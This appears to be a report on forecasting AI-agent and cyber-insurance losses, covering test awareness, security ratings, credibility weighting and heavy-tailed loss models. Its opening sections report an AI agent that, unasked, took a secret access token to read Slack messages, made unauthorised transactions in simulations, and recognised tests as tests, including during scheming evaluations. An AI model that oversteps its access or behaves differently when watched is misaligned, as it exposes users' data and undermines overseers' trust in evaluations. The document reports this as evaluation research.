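Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for replies that the model had written to real conversations was 5.1%, close to the rate for real use.

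A model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. In tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a possible test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Suppose the retailer's agent recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 test tasks as tests and handles them with special care, and its one failure is among the other 1,000. If it recognises no tasks as tests in real use, the retailer should expect 1,000 wrong refunds in a million, ten times the simple estimate. The simple estimate can also be too high, because a model that treats every task as unreal may be careless.

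Realistic tests are harder to build for agents than for chatbots, because an agent acts on files and accounts that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge comparing simulated and real records of coding work mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code and other aids raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

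OpenAI used this approach to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Leaving out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness hardly changed the gap between them, which supports the ranking of the two models. Astra's forecast rate of about 630 severe flags per million tasks is much less certain, and a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

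### From a bad output to a loss

Suppose the estimate of 100 wrong refunds is exactly right. Ninety are for $50 and ten are for $5,000, a total of $54,500. If a clerk checks every refund above $500 and stops nine of the ten large ones, the retailer pays out $9,500. If the retailer then recovers half of the small refunds, it loses $7,250. The failure rate is the same in each case, but the loss depends on human checks, on whether the retailer can reverse a payment and on how much money each mistake put at risk.

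Human checks also help some models more than others. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, with and without instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The instructions cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. A pricing formula with one fixed discount for this safeguard would therefore be wrong for at least one of these models.

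*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent may score well while bypassing security policies or ignoring a requirement to ask for confirmation. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In real use, the same action could cause no loss or an expensive breach, depending on what the messages contained and who later saw them.

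These studies count bad replies, failed tasks or flagged actions, and none of them links a test result to a paid loss. So far, the evidence supports using test scores only as rough forecasts of how a model will behave.

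## Cyber security ratings compared with insurance claims

Cyber insurers already use the kind of score that insurers of AI agents want, and some analysts have compared those scores with claims. This is the closest available comparison to a test of scores for AI agents. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan a company's internet-facing systems from outside for problems such as unpatched software or machines that send spam, and turn the findings into a security rating. Brokers and researchers have matched these ratings with the recorded incidents of thousands of companies.

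### From 365,000 ratings to about 375 incidents

Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, tested Bitsight's ratings in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. It could use only organisations that had bought cyber insurance through it, about 12,000 of them, with almost 16,000 company-years of data. At the reported incident rate of 2.35%, they had about 375 incidents. Bitsight's announcement (2022) said the analysis used data on 365,000 organisations, but most of these were not in the comparison.

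The analysts defined an incident as a malicious attack between 2018 and 2021 that led to a claim or a notification to an insurer. They compared each company's rating at the start of a year with its number of incidents during that year, so an attack couldn't lower the rating that was supposed to predict it. The overall rating and 13 of its components each had a statistically significant correlation with incidents.

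Marsh McLennan published the relative risk for each band of ratings, but not the number of companies in each band or their incident rates, so the last two columns of this table use invented figures that fit the overall rate of 2.35%.

| Bitsight rating | Relative risk | Share of company-years (invented) | Implied incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 700–750 | 1.1 | 30% | 1.8% |
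| 650–700 | 1.5 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 500–650 | 3.2 | 13% | 5.1% |
| 300–500 | 4.8 | 2% | 7.7% |

With this split, 92% of the worst-rated companies would have no incident during the year, and the AUC of the five bands would be about 0.62. Discrimination would be weak despite the almost fivefold difference in risk, because so few companies are in the riskiest band. The actual AUC may be higher or lower. The analysts used a rank-biserial correlation, which is AUC on a different scale (0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.5 and −1 to a perfect 1), but they show the values only as points on a chart. Calibration couldn't be tested because a Bitsight rating doesn't predict a rate, and the results include no loss amounts.

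The overall rating ranked fifth among the 14 measures. The strongest was patching cadence, which reflects how quickly a company fixes known flaws in its software. Marsh McLennan explains that the most predictive components had little weight in the overall rating, and says Bitsight planned to revise the rating based partly on this study. A fair test of the revised rating would need incidents from after 2021. Scores such as CORTEX could have the same weighting problem, because their designers chose the weights by judgement.

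For the 13 components, companies with the worst grades had roughly two to five times the risk of those with an A. In the raw figures, risk sometimes fell as grades got worse. The analysts attributed this to chance and often averaged the figures for neighbouring grades, so risk rises more smoothly from grade to grade in the published figures than in the raw ones.

Marsh McLennan chose the method and did not share its claims data, which gives the study some independence from Bitsight. Both firms still had a commercial interest in the result. Insurers that write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use Bitsight's data, and the paper advises companies to bring up Bitsight's measures when they negotiate cover, which Marsh McLennan sells. The paper doesn't say who paid for the work.

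### More studies from the same broker

SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* also uses Marsh McLennan's incident data, covering about 12,000 companies from 2019 to 2021. It counts accidents as well as attacks, and includes events that might lead to a claim later. The incident rate was 3.1%. Seven measures correlated significantly with incidents after a correction for testing many measures at once, but SecurityScorecard's overall grade isn't among them. The strongest correlation was for endpoint security, the protection of laptops, phones and other devices.

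The correlations again appear only on a chart, this time without relative risks. SecurityScorecard published the results in a brochure that offers a free account, and five of the nine people on the project team worked for the company.

The most striking numbers in the brochure concern size. The incident rate was 1.6% for companies with less than $100 million in revenue, 7% for those with $100 million to $500 million, 9.3% for those with $500 million to $1 billion, and 9.9% above that. The largest companies had about six times the rate of the smallest, a bigger difference than the one between Bitsight's best and worst bands. (These figures also imply an overall rate of about 3.9%, and the brochure doesn't explain why it reports 3.1%.)

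When the analysts looked at each size group separately, they found a leading predictor in three of the four groups, so company size probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. They also split the companies by sector, which left too few incidents to support reliable conclusions. For arts and entertainment, they name three predictive measures, although the 172 companies in that group had only six or seven incidents in total.

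Marsh McLennan (2023) later compared individual security controls. Companies that automated "hardening", which keeps every machine on a secure configuration, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. The ratio was 2.9 for managing administrator privileges and 2.2 for patching serious flaws within seven days, which only 24% of the organisations did. It was 1.4 for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, and only when MFA covered all sensitive data, remote logins and administrator accounts. Hardening's top ranking was a surprise, because insurers had most often recommended other controls, including MFA.

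A company that automates hardening probably does many other things well, and the ratio for hardening includes their effects too. Marsh McLennan nevertheless presents these ratios as the power of each control to prevent attacks. The firm had its own interest in the subject, since further results were to be used in a model of cyber losses.

### What a rating adds to size and sector

An underwriter knows a company's size and sector without buying a rating, so the rating is useful only if it improves predictions based on those two facts. Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, tested this on 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas. They trained machine-learning models on 70% of the companies, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Headcount and sector alone gave an AUC of 0.765. Adding Bitsight's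 ratings raised it to 0.778, and adding data on the companies' suppliers raised it to 0.788.

A model using only size and sector achieved about 95% of the improvement over guessing that the model with ratings did. Adding the ratings gave a statistically reliable but small further improvement. Bitsight supplied data and feedback for the project and had no reason to want that improvement to be small.

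The simple model's results may overstate its accuracy, however. The researchers relied on public information about breaches, and US health-care companies have special duties to report theirs. A model that uses sector as an input may therefore partly predict which companies report breaches rather than which companies suffer them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is inconsistent.

Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025), in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, tried describing each company in much more detail, with 527 items such as location, opening hours and customer reviews. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On test data, models with only revenue and industry scored below 0.63, and the best model with the extra items scored 0.644. Models with the extra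 items scored as high as 0.88 on their own training data, a sign that they had partly memorised it.

The researchers call the improvement substantial, which seems overstated. Their random split could also put different years of the same company in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier. More importantly, every company-year in the data appears to contain at least one recorded incident. The models therefore predict which kind of incident a company had, while an insurer first needs to know whether a company will have one.

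The insurer's own judgement is a tougher baseline. Whitehouse, Luo and Morrison (2025), in *Moody's and Fortune 500 company*, used it to test company data that their employer, Moody's, sells to insurers. The claims, from an unnamed insurer, concerned general liability, professional and financial risks, not cyber attacks, but the same design could test almost any score. The first model used only the insurer's policy data, including the premium, which already reflects the underwriter's view of the customer. The researchers then added industry, company age, financial figures and finally Moody's estimate of how likely the company was to default on its debts. They tested each model on policies held back from training.

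The models became better at predicting which policies would have a claim, but the study shows the size of each gain only in charts. The default probability, the closest thing in the study to a risk score, differed little between policies with and without claims. Company age made predictions of loss size less accurate in both the insurer's portfolios. The study goes further on calibration than the two rating studies. When the researchers sorted policies into ten groups by predicted loss, the average actual losses followed the predictions closely.

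Among the most creditworthy companies in these data, losses rose as the probability of default fell. This correlation could mislead, because good credit doesn't cause large losses. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the cause is company size, since large companies tend to have both better credit and larger claims.

### Size, threat and detection

A security rating can appear to predict incidents when it only reflects company size. Suppose 1,000 small companies have an incident rate of 1% and 1,000 large ones have a rate of 8%, regardless of their ratings. Scanners find more flaws at large companies because there are more systems to scan, so 800 of the large companies and 100 of the small ones get a poor rating. The 900 companies with poor ratings would have 65 incidents, a rate of 7.2%, and the 1,100 with good ratings would have 25, a rate of 2.3%. The rate is about three times as high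 for companies with poor ratings, even though ratings make no difference among companies of the same size.

*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group of 12 cyber insurance professionals, who treated headcount as a guide to how much a company has for criminals to attack. Marsh McLennan describes no adjustment for size or sector in its Bitsight study, so company size may explain some of the 4.8-fold difference. For AI agents, the amount of use would have a similar effect. A retailer's busiest agent will have the most incidents, and if it also has the most complicated set-up, it may get the worst test score.

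The distortion can also hide the benefits of good security. In *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, Woods and Böhme (2021) treat incidents as the result of underlying factors such as threat, exposure and security. Analysts can't observe these factors directly, so they infer them from indicators such as how quickly a company installs updates. Woods and Böhme show that simple correlations can link more security spending, or more updates, with more successful attacks. For example, a bank spends more on security than a bakery because more criminals target it, so comparing only spending and attacks might wrongly suggest that the bank should spend less.

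The review finds that once studies account for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences in how often attackers succeed, especially when a study combines several indicators. This is a reason not to read too much into the small gain Hu and colleagues found, because headcount and sector are rough measures of exposure and threat. A better adjustment might make the ratings look either more or less useful.

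How much this matters depends on what the rating is for. An insurer can set prices with a rating that is only a proxy for company size, as long as it doesn't charge for size twice. A company that pays to improve its rating is assuming that the improvement will cause fewer attacks, which none of these correlations establishes.

Differences in detection are a separate problem. Suppose attackers succeed each year at 4% of well-defended companies and 8% of badly defended ones. If the well-defended companies notice 90% of these attacks and the others notice 45%, both groups will report a rate of 3.6%, and a rating that correctly tells them apart will appear to have no predictive value. Late detection is another reason not to run a backtest too early. Guo and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which the average data breach took more than 200 days to detect.

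### Customers the insurer turned away

Claims data cover only companies that an insurer accepted, and the insurer may have used the score to choose them. The professionals in the focus group already used outside scans from Bitsight and SecurityScorecard. They also relied on interviews with a company's head of security, and one participant considered such unquantifiable evidence at least as important as the numbers.

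Suppose well-rated applicants have an incident rate of 2% and badly rated ones have a rate of 8%. Half of the badly rated applicants have good backups and trained staff, which lower their rate to 4%, and the other half have a rate of 12%. If the underwriter identifies the riskier half in interviews and rejects them, the badly rated customers in the claims data will have a rate of 4%. That is twice the rate of well-rated customers, even though badly rated applicants have four times the rate of well-rated applicants. The gap narrows further if the insurer makes badly rated customers improve their defences before the policy starts.

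To measure the full difference, an insurer would have to follow the applicants it rejected. They may have no other insurer, in which case they would have no reason to tell anyone in the industry about an attack.

### Wrong answers on the application form

Many cyber insurers still depend on what applicants say about themselves. For *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine underwriters in the UK. Eight used forms filled in by applicants, and one used on-site audits. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, because good answers can earn a discount. Trout and colleagues also note that policyholders often answer incorrectly because they misunderstand the question.

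Some forms make an honest answer misleading. Nurse and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether a company tests its defences every quarter. A company that tests them every month may have to answer "no". Random errors of this kind put safe and risky companies in the same group, so a useful control looks less effective than it is.

Checking the answers can introduce a different error if insurers check only some of them. In Panda and colleagues' model, the insurer audits customers only after a breach, because it would be wasteful to investigate people who may never claim. Suppose 1,000 customers say they use MFA, 1,000 say they don't, and both groups have 50 incidents because MFA makes no difference. Of the customers who say they use MFA, 200 are wrong, and they have 10 of the incidents. The insurer's audits identify the 10 customers who had those incidents, and it moves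 them to the other group. Its records now show 40 incidents among 990 customers with MFA (4.0%) and 60 among 1,010 without it (5.9%), so MFA wrongly appears to cut the risk by about a third.

The insurer could avoid this by auditing a random sample of all its customers, including those without claims. External scans also avoid the problem of false answers, but they can't show whether a company's backups work or its staff recognise fraudulent emails. A similar scan of the retailer's agent might find a weak login page, but it wouldn't show whether a clerk checks large refunds.

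### Loss ratios as evidence of skill

Insurers' financial results might offer a simpler test. An insurer that assesses cyber risk better than its competitors should have a lower loss ratio, which is the share of premiums it pays out in claims. Suppose the loss ratios of cyber insurers in a market range from 40% to 114%, a gap of 74 points.

Price alone could produce that gap. The best and worst insurers might have equally risky customers and each pay $4 million in claims. If the best collects $10 million in premiums and the worst collects $3.5 million, their loss ratios are 40% and 114%. The worst insurer may have assessed every customer correctly and cut its prices to win business. Luck could also produce the gap, because a single $7.4 million claim adds 74 points to the loss ratio of an insurer with $10 million in premiums.

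Trout and colleagues describe an abrupt swing in cyber insurance premiums in 2020 and 2021, driven by a surge in ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Two insurers with identical customers and claims could have reported very different ratios of claims to premiums in those years if one had raised its prices a few months before the other.

Lower claim rates than rivals' would be better evidence of an insurer's skill, provided that the difference lasted for several years and the insurers had customers of similar size and sector on similar policy terms. Even then, this would be evidence about the insurer's whole process of selecting and advising customers, and the rating might have contributed little to that process.

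### A score with new results every month

Ratings of companies are hard to test because incidents are rare and often secret. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) avoids much of this difficulty by scoring software flaws. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each publicly known flaw within the next 30 days. The model uses information such as the flaw's age, the software's vendor and whether anyone has published code for an attack. It produces new scores daily, and anyone can download past scores.

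Empirical Security, which builds the EPSS model, tested the scores against their definition by taking those from 1 February 2025 and recording which flaws attackers exploited over the next 30 days (*EPSS*). The company's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws each month. One month therefore provides about 30 times as many outcomes as the Bitsight study had over four years.

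Companies use EPSS to decide which flaws to fix first. Its developers judge it by efficiency, the share of prioritised flaws that attackers go on to exploit, and coverage, the share of exploited flaws that the company had prioritised. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compares three versions of EPSS using exploitation data from December 2022, with each version set to the score threshold that best balanced the two measures.

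| EPSS version | Fix flaws scored at or above | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 78.5% | 67.8% |

If attackers exploited 1,000 flaws in a month, a company using version 3 in this way would fix about 864 flaws, including 678 of the exploited ones. It would miss the other 322 exploited flaws. The researchers appear to have found the best thresholds using the same month's outcomes, so a company that used them the following month might do slightly worse.

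The latest published result, in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, is a score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on 4 May 2026. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Both versions were tested on the same data, so an easier month can't explain the improvement. The score measures ranking but not calibration.

EPSS has been compared with an explicit alternative from the beginning. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compared the first model with a rule of fixing the flaws with the highest severity scores, and estimated how much less work EPSS would need to cover the same share of exploited flaws. The model's makers still run the main tests themselves and don't share its data or code. But because old scores remain public, an outsider with independent records of attacks could repeat the comparison.

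Even with so many outcomes, what a score means can change. EPSS probabilities shifted between versions 3 and 4, and Empirical Security thinks this is likely because it had added malware data to its record of attacks. An insurer that began to count near misses as incidents would cause the same kind of shift in a score for AI agents, even if the agents hadn't changed.

EPSS also leaves out the company's own defences and the damage an attack would do, so it can't predict a loss. The retailer could use the same method to test a score that predicts wrong refunds, which may happen often enough to count every month, but not one that predicts $10 million losses.

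## Estimating rates and severity from few, very unequal losses

Analysts who test scores for AI agents will have far fewer outcomes than EPSS provides in a month, and a handful of those outcomes may account for most of the losses. Cyber insurers already have this problem. *Cyber Risk*, a 2025 research paper by Lopez, Denuit and colleagues for the Casualty Actuarial Society, cites a survey of the French market in which cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 167%. Without 4 of the 182 claims, the ratio would have been 85%, so those four cost about as much as the other 178 together.

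A count of 182 claims gives a fairly precise claim rate, with a margin of error of about 15% if the claims are independent. The same claims give a poor estimate of the average cost, which depends on how many claims like those four happen to be in the sample. Actuaries therefore usually model frequency and severity separately.

### Claim counts and the rule of three

The simplest model for claim counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that claims happen independently at a constant rate. For a portfolio with 20 expected claims, it gives the earlier range of about 11 to 29. Real counts often vary more, because a new method of attack can raise everyone's rate in the same year. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the rate vary. If the rate's standard deviation is half its average, the range for the same portfolio widens to between 4 and 46.

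The choice between these models can determine the conclusion of a backtest. In the hypothetical test of 1,000 deployments, the score predicted 31 claims and 62 occurred. Under the Poisson model, a result like this would almost never occur by chance. Under this negative binomial model, 62 or more claims occur about one year in 20, so the same result is much weaker evidence of poor calibration.

A record with no incidents is weak evidence of a very low incident rate unless it covers a lot of exposure. If a company has run agents for 1,000 deployment-years without an incident, it can rule out only rates above about 0.3% a year at 95% confidence, because at that rate it would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after n units of exposure with no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n. To show that incidents happen less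 than once in 10,000 deployment-years, the company would need about 30,000 deployment-years without one, or about 60,000 if it notices only half of its incidents.

### Blending one company's record with its class

Few companies have enough claims to estimate a rate of their own. Actuaries use credibility weighting to combine a company's record with that of similar companies:

blended rate = Z × company's own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

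Z = exposure ÷ (exposure + K)

Z is the weight on the company's own record. K is the variance due to chance in one unit of exposure, divided by the variance of the true rates among companies in the class. The more those true rates differ, the smaller K is and the more a company's own record counts.

In a hypothetical class, the average claim rate is 2% per deployment-year, and the companies' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. K is then about 0.02 ÷ 0.01² = 200. A company with 3 claims in 50 deployment-years has its own rate of 6%, but its Z is 50 ÷ (50 + 200) = 0.2, so its blended rate is 2.8%. With no claims, the blended rate would be 1.6%. The retailer, with one agent in use for one year, would have a Z of about 0.005.

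For a customer like the retailer, the estimate comes almost entirely from the class, and a risk score is in effect a way of choosing the class. An insurer could therefore test the score by calculating blended rates twice, once with each score band as its own class and once with all customers in a single class, and checking which set better predicts the following year's claims.

Lopez and colleagues extend the same idea to companies that belong to several groups at once. In their mixed Poisson model, the logarithm of a company's expected number of claims is the sum of terms for its exposure, its known features and "random effects" for unmeasured differences between countries or sectors. Two energy companies share the energy effect, so their claim rates rise and fall together. In the paper's simulated portfolio, the odds of an incident are about 38% higher in a sector one standard deviation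 above average and about 18% higher in a country one standard deviation above average.

The method can also include an expert's guess. The analyst measures how well each possible rate fits the claims, subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the rate's distance from the guess, and chooses the rate with the highest result. As claims accumulate, the guess matters less. For an AI agent, the guess could be the failure rate from tests before release.

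The paper calculates a premium for a large US energy company with $200 million in revenue. The model estimates a 59% chance of at least one incident in a year, which corresponds to an average of 0.89 incidents. The policy covers business interruption from some kinds of attack, with a deductible of $100,000. About 29.8% of incidents are of a type the policy covers, the company fails to stop 90.5% of those, and the average payment is $120,000. Multiplying these three figures gives an average of $32,360 per incident. Multiplying that by 0.89 incidents a year gives a premium of $28,800 before expenses and profit.

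This premium illustrates how to use the model but is not a tested price. Many of the parameters come from a survey of companies by the insurer Hiscox, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell how representative the survey's sample is. The share of incidents that lead to a payment is also inconsistent, at 45.6% in the example's text but 27% in its calculation. With the higher share, the premium would be about $48,700.

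### A body and a tail

For ordinary losses, actuaries often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Cyber losses tend to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total, and a lognormal curve can understate those losses. Actuaries therefore often fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above some threshold:

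chance that such a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y = (1 + y ÷ scale)^(−tail index)

For a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold come close to this shape, whatever the smaller losses look like. The tail index measures how heavy the tail is, and a lower index means a heavier tail. (Some papers, including that of Lopez and colleagues, use the same name for 1 divided by this number.)

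Lopez and colleagues simulate the number of records stolen in data breaches, drawing 84% of breaches from lognormal distributions and the rest from generalised Pareto distributions that start at about 28,000 records. The analyst still has to convert stolen records into money, and the paper gives two published formulas for doing so. For a breach of 3 billion accounts, about the size of Yahoo's in 2013, one formula gives a cost of roughly $35 billion and the other $3.7 billion.

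A threshold set too high leaves few losses to fit, and one set too low lets ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, used the lowest threshold at which a statistical test didn't reject the generalised Pareto shape. That threshold fell near the middle of the recorded losses, whereas analysts of other operational losses usually treat only the top 10% as the tail. The choice of threshold can change the estimate substantially. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, applied two automatic methods for choosing it to the number of accounts affected by negligence. One kept the 27 largest events and gave an index of 0.74, while the other kept 2,055 and gave 0.38.

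After choosing a threshold, analysts usually calculate the index with the Hill estimator. They divide each loss above the threshold by the threshold, average the natural logarithms of the results, and divide 1 by that average. With a threshold of $1 million and losses of $1.5 million, $2 million, $3 million and $20 million, the average logarithm is 1.30 and the index is 0.77. If the victim of the largest loss later settles for $4 million, the index becomes 1.12.

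In practice, four losses are far too few to estimate the tail index reliably. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses in the tail, so distinguishing an index of 0.9 from an index of 1 requires about 310 tail losses.

### What the tail index means

In the simplest Pareto distribution, the smallest possible loss is 1 and the chance of a loss above x is x^(−tail index). The table compares three values of the index.

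| Tail index | Median loss | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Average loss | Average with each loss capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 22 | 100 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 316 | about 5,600 | Infinite | 8.6 |

The medians are close together, so an analyst who looked only at typical losses would hardly notice the difference. At an index of 0.8, a loss ten times as large is only 6.3 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average than the one before. The sample average therefore never settles, and it typically doubles each time the number of losses grows sixteenfold.

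A company can lose only a finite amount of money, so when a loss model has an infinite average, the true average depends on the maximum possible loss, which may be far larger than any loss in the data.

### The dispute over the average cyber loss

An insurer that covered cyber losses without any limit would need to know the average loss to set a price, so it matters whether that average is finite. Eling and colleagues found an index below 1 in most of their data and concluded that the average is usually infinite. They used three sources. Advisen is a commercial database that collects incidents from news, court records and regulators. SAS is a database of publicly reported business losses above $100,000. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) keeps a public list of data breaches. Some of their estimates follow.

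| Database and type of event | Measure | Events in the tail | Tail index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | Money | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | Money | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | Money | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | Money | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| PRC, malicious | Records | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |

The evidence is much stronger for records than for money. The researchers estimated the index for each of the four sets of money losses, using two ways of choosing the threshold, and six of the eight intervals include 1. For malicious attacks, which are most of what cyber insurance covers, the money data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite average.

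*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower indices for 3,792 losses from Advisen. One method, which fits a single Pareto curve from the smallest loss upwards, gave 0.09 for the information sector, where the smallest loss was $1. That curve implies that one loss in ten exceeds about $129 billion, but the largest of the sector's 668 losses was $5 billion. An index this low shows that the curve is wrong for small losses, and it is poor evidence about large ones.

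A more useful test in the same paper leaves out the very largest losses. Records of these losses may be inaccurate, because amounts above $1 billion are often rounded and companies may never pay the full amount a court awards. The estimator corrects for the missing losses, so if the records are accurate and the tail is truly Pareto, leaving some out should hardly change the index. Yet in finance and administrative services, two of the five sectors examined, the index rose from below 1 to above 1. The average loss in those sectors therefore looks infinite when a few of the largest records are included and finite when they are left out.

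In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) found that cybercrime losses in France had a heavy tail but a finite average, contrary to the conclusion of Eling and colleagues. They analysed more than 200,000 complaints to the Gendarmerie, the police force for rural areas and the edges of towns. They fitted one model to the whole range of losses, using an algorithm that found the tail threshold automatically.

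The results probably disagree partly because the victims in the two sets of data differ. The French complaints come from individuals and companies outside the big cities, while large companies, mostly American, are prominent in the public databases. A large company can lose $1 billion, far more than a person defrauded of their savings. Both results could be right for their own populations, and neither necessarily applies to businesses that use AI agents.

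Another likely cause is selective recording of loss amounts. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) analysed a version of Advisen in which only 4,667 of 132,126 events, or 3.5%, had a recorded amount. If the chance that an amount becomes public doubles with each tenfold rise in the loss, a true tail index of 1.2 will look like 0.9, and a finite average will look infinite. A fixed minimum, such as SAS's $100,000, raises the median by removing small losses but leaves the index of a true Pareto tail unchanged.

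Eling and colleagues looked for this kind of selection by comparing incidents from the six months before and the six months after US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They found no clear change in losses or the size of the victims. This is mildly reassuring, but few incidents had a known loss, and the test covered only breaches of personal data.

The estimators differ too. Eling and colleagues found in simulations that their combination of threshold methods and the Hill estimator gave indices that were too low, so they preferred to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the losses' sizes and ranks. For malicious attacks in Advisen, this raised the index from 0.84 to 0.90. The change is small compared with the width of the intervals, so a better estimator alone won't settle the dispute.

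### What a policy limit changes

An insurer can often avoid the question, because it pays nothing above the policy limit. At an index of 0.8, the average loss is infinite, but if each loss is capped at 100 times the smallest loss, the average is about 8.6 times the smallest loss. If the smallest loss is $10,000 and the limit is $1 million, the insurer pays about $86,000 per claim on average, ignoring any deductible. About 2.5% of claims reach the limit, and they account for 29% of the total amount paid.

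An analyst can test this figure. If the model is right and the claims are independent, the average of 1,000 payments will fall between about $74,000 and $97,000 in 95% of samples. With only 100 claims, the range is roughly $50,000 to $120,000, which is narrow enough to rule out a prediction of $20,000. An analyst could not test the uncapped average this way, however many claims there were.

The cap also makes the average less sensitive to errors in the index. Eling and colleagues give an interval of 0.63 to 1.17 for the index of malicious attacks in Advisen. Across that interval, the capped average falls from 13.1 to 4.2, which is still a wide range for setting a price, while the uncapped average falls from infinity to 6.9.

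A limit helps only if it lies within the range where the insurer has seen many losses. Peters and colleagues calculated the most that a cautious company worth $1 billion would pay for cover of up to $100 million per loss. That limit is about 1,000 times the median loss in the finance sector. Leaving out the largest losses cut this maximum premium by up to 86% in finance and up to 99.6% in public administration.

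Lopez and colleagues add that an insurer still has to understand the tail to choose a sensible limit, and that customers may not want a policy that covers only a small part of a disaster. The victim still bears any loss above the limit. A score that predicts capped payments well may therefore be good enough for the retailer's insurer but not for the retailer. A limit on each policy also doesn't remove accumulation risk.

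### Backtesting a severity forecast

The simplest way to test a severity forecast is to count how many losses exceed a predicted percentile. Suppose a model predicts that 1% of losses will exceed $5 million. Among 400 losses, about four should exceed that amount, and anything from one to eight is compatible with the prediction. If the true share were 2%, the model would still pass this test about 59% of the time. The test is much stronger at the 90th percentile, where the model predicts that 40 losses will exceed the threshold. If the true share there were 20% instead of 10%, the model would almost certainly fail.

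The probability integral transform uses every loss, not only those above a single threshold. For each loss, the analyst records the model's predicted probability of a smaller loss. If the model gives a 70% probability to losses below $50,000, a loss of $50,000 gets the value 0.70. If the model is correct, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the model underestimates large losses, and too many near 0.5 mean that its predictions are too spread out.

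This puts losses from very different customers on one scale. A $9,000 loss at the retailer and a $9 million loss at a bank can both have a value of 0.95. It also works when the average loss is infinite. It tests calibration but not discrimination, so a model that gives every customer the same prediction can pass.

To compare two models, the analyst needs a single number for each. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score, which is higher when the model assigned more probability to the loss that occurred.

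Suppose two Pareto models of loss size have a minimum loss of 1, one with a tail index of 0.8 and the other with 1.5, which gives a lighter tail. A loss of 2 favours the lighter tail by 0.14 points of log-likelihood, and a loss of 100 favours the heavier tail by 2.6. It would take about 18 losses of 2 to cancel out one loss of 100, so a single large loss strongly affects the comparison but doesn't settle it.

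Another proper rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible amount, the analyst takes the predicted chance that the loss would be no larger than that amount, then subtracts 1 if the actual loss was no larger and 0 if it was. The score is the sum of the squared differences over all amounts, and lower is better. If the average loss is infinite, the average score never settles either, but an insurer can avoid this by stopping the sum at the policy limit.

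Squared error, a common measure of accuracy, works badly when a few losses are far larger than the rest. Suppose that, on 999 of 1,000 losses, model A is wrong by $10,000 each time and model B by $100,000. The last loss is $50 million, for which A predicted $100,000 and B predicted $2 million. B has the lower total squared error, even though its errors on the other 999 losses were ten times larger and its prediction for the last one was still far too low. When the tail index is 2 or less, the average squared error does not converge to a finite value, so the model that scores better can keep changing with each new record loss.

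### Whether cyber risk categories forecast losses

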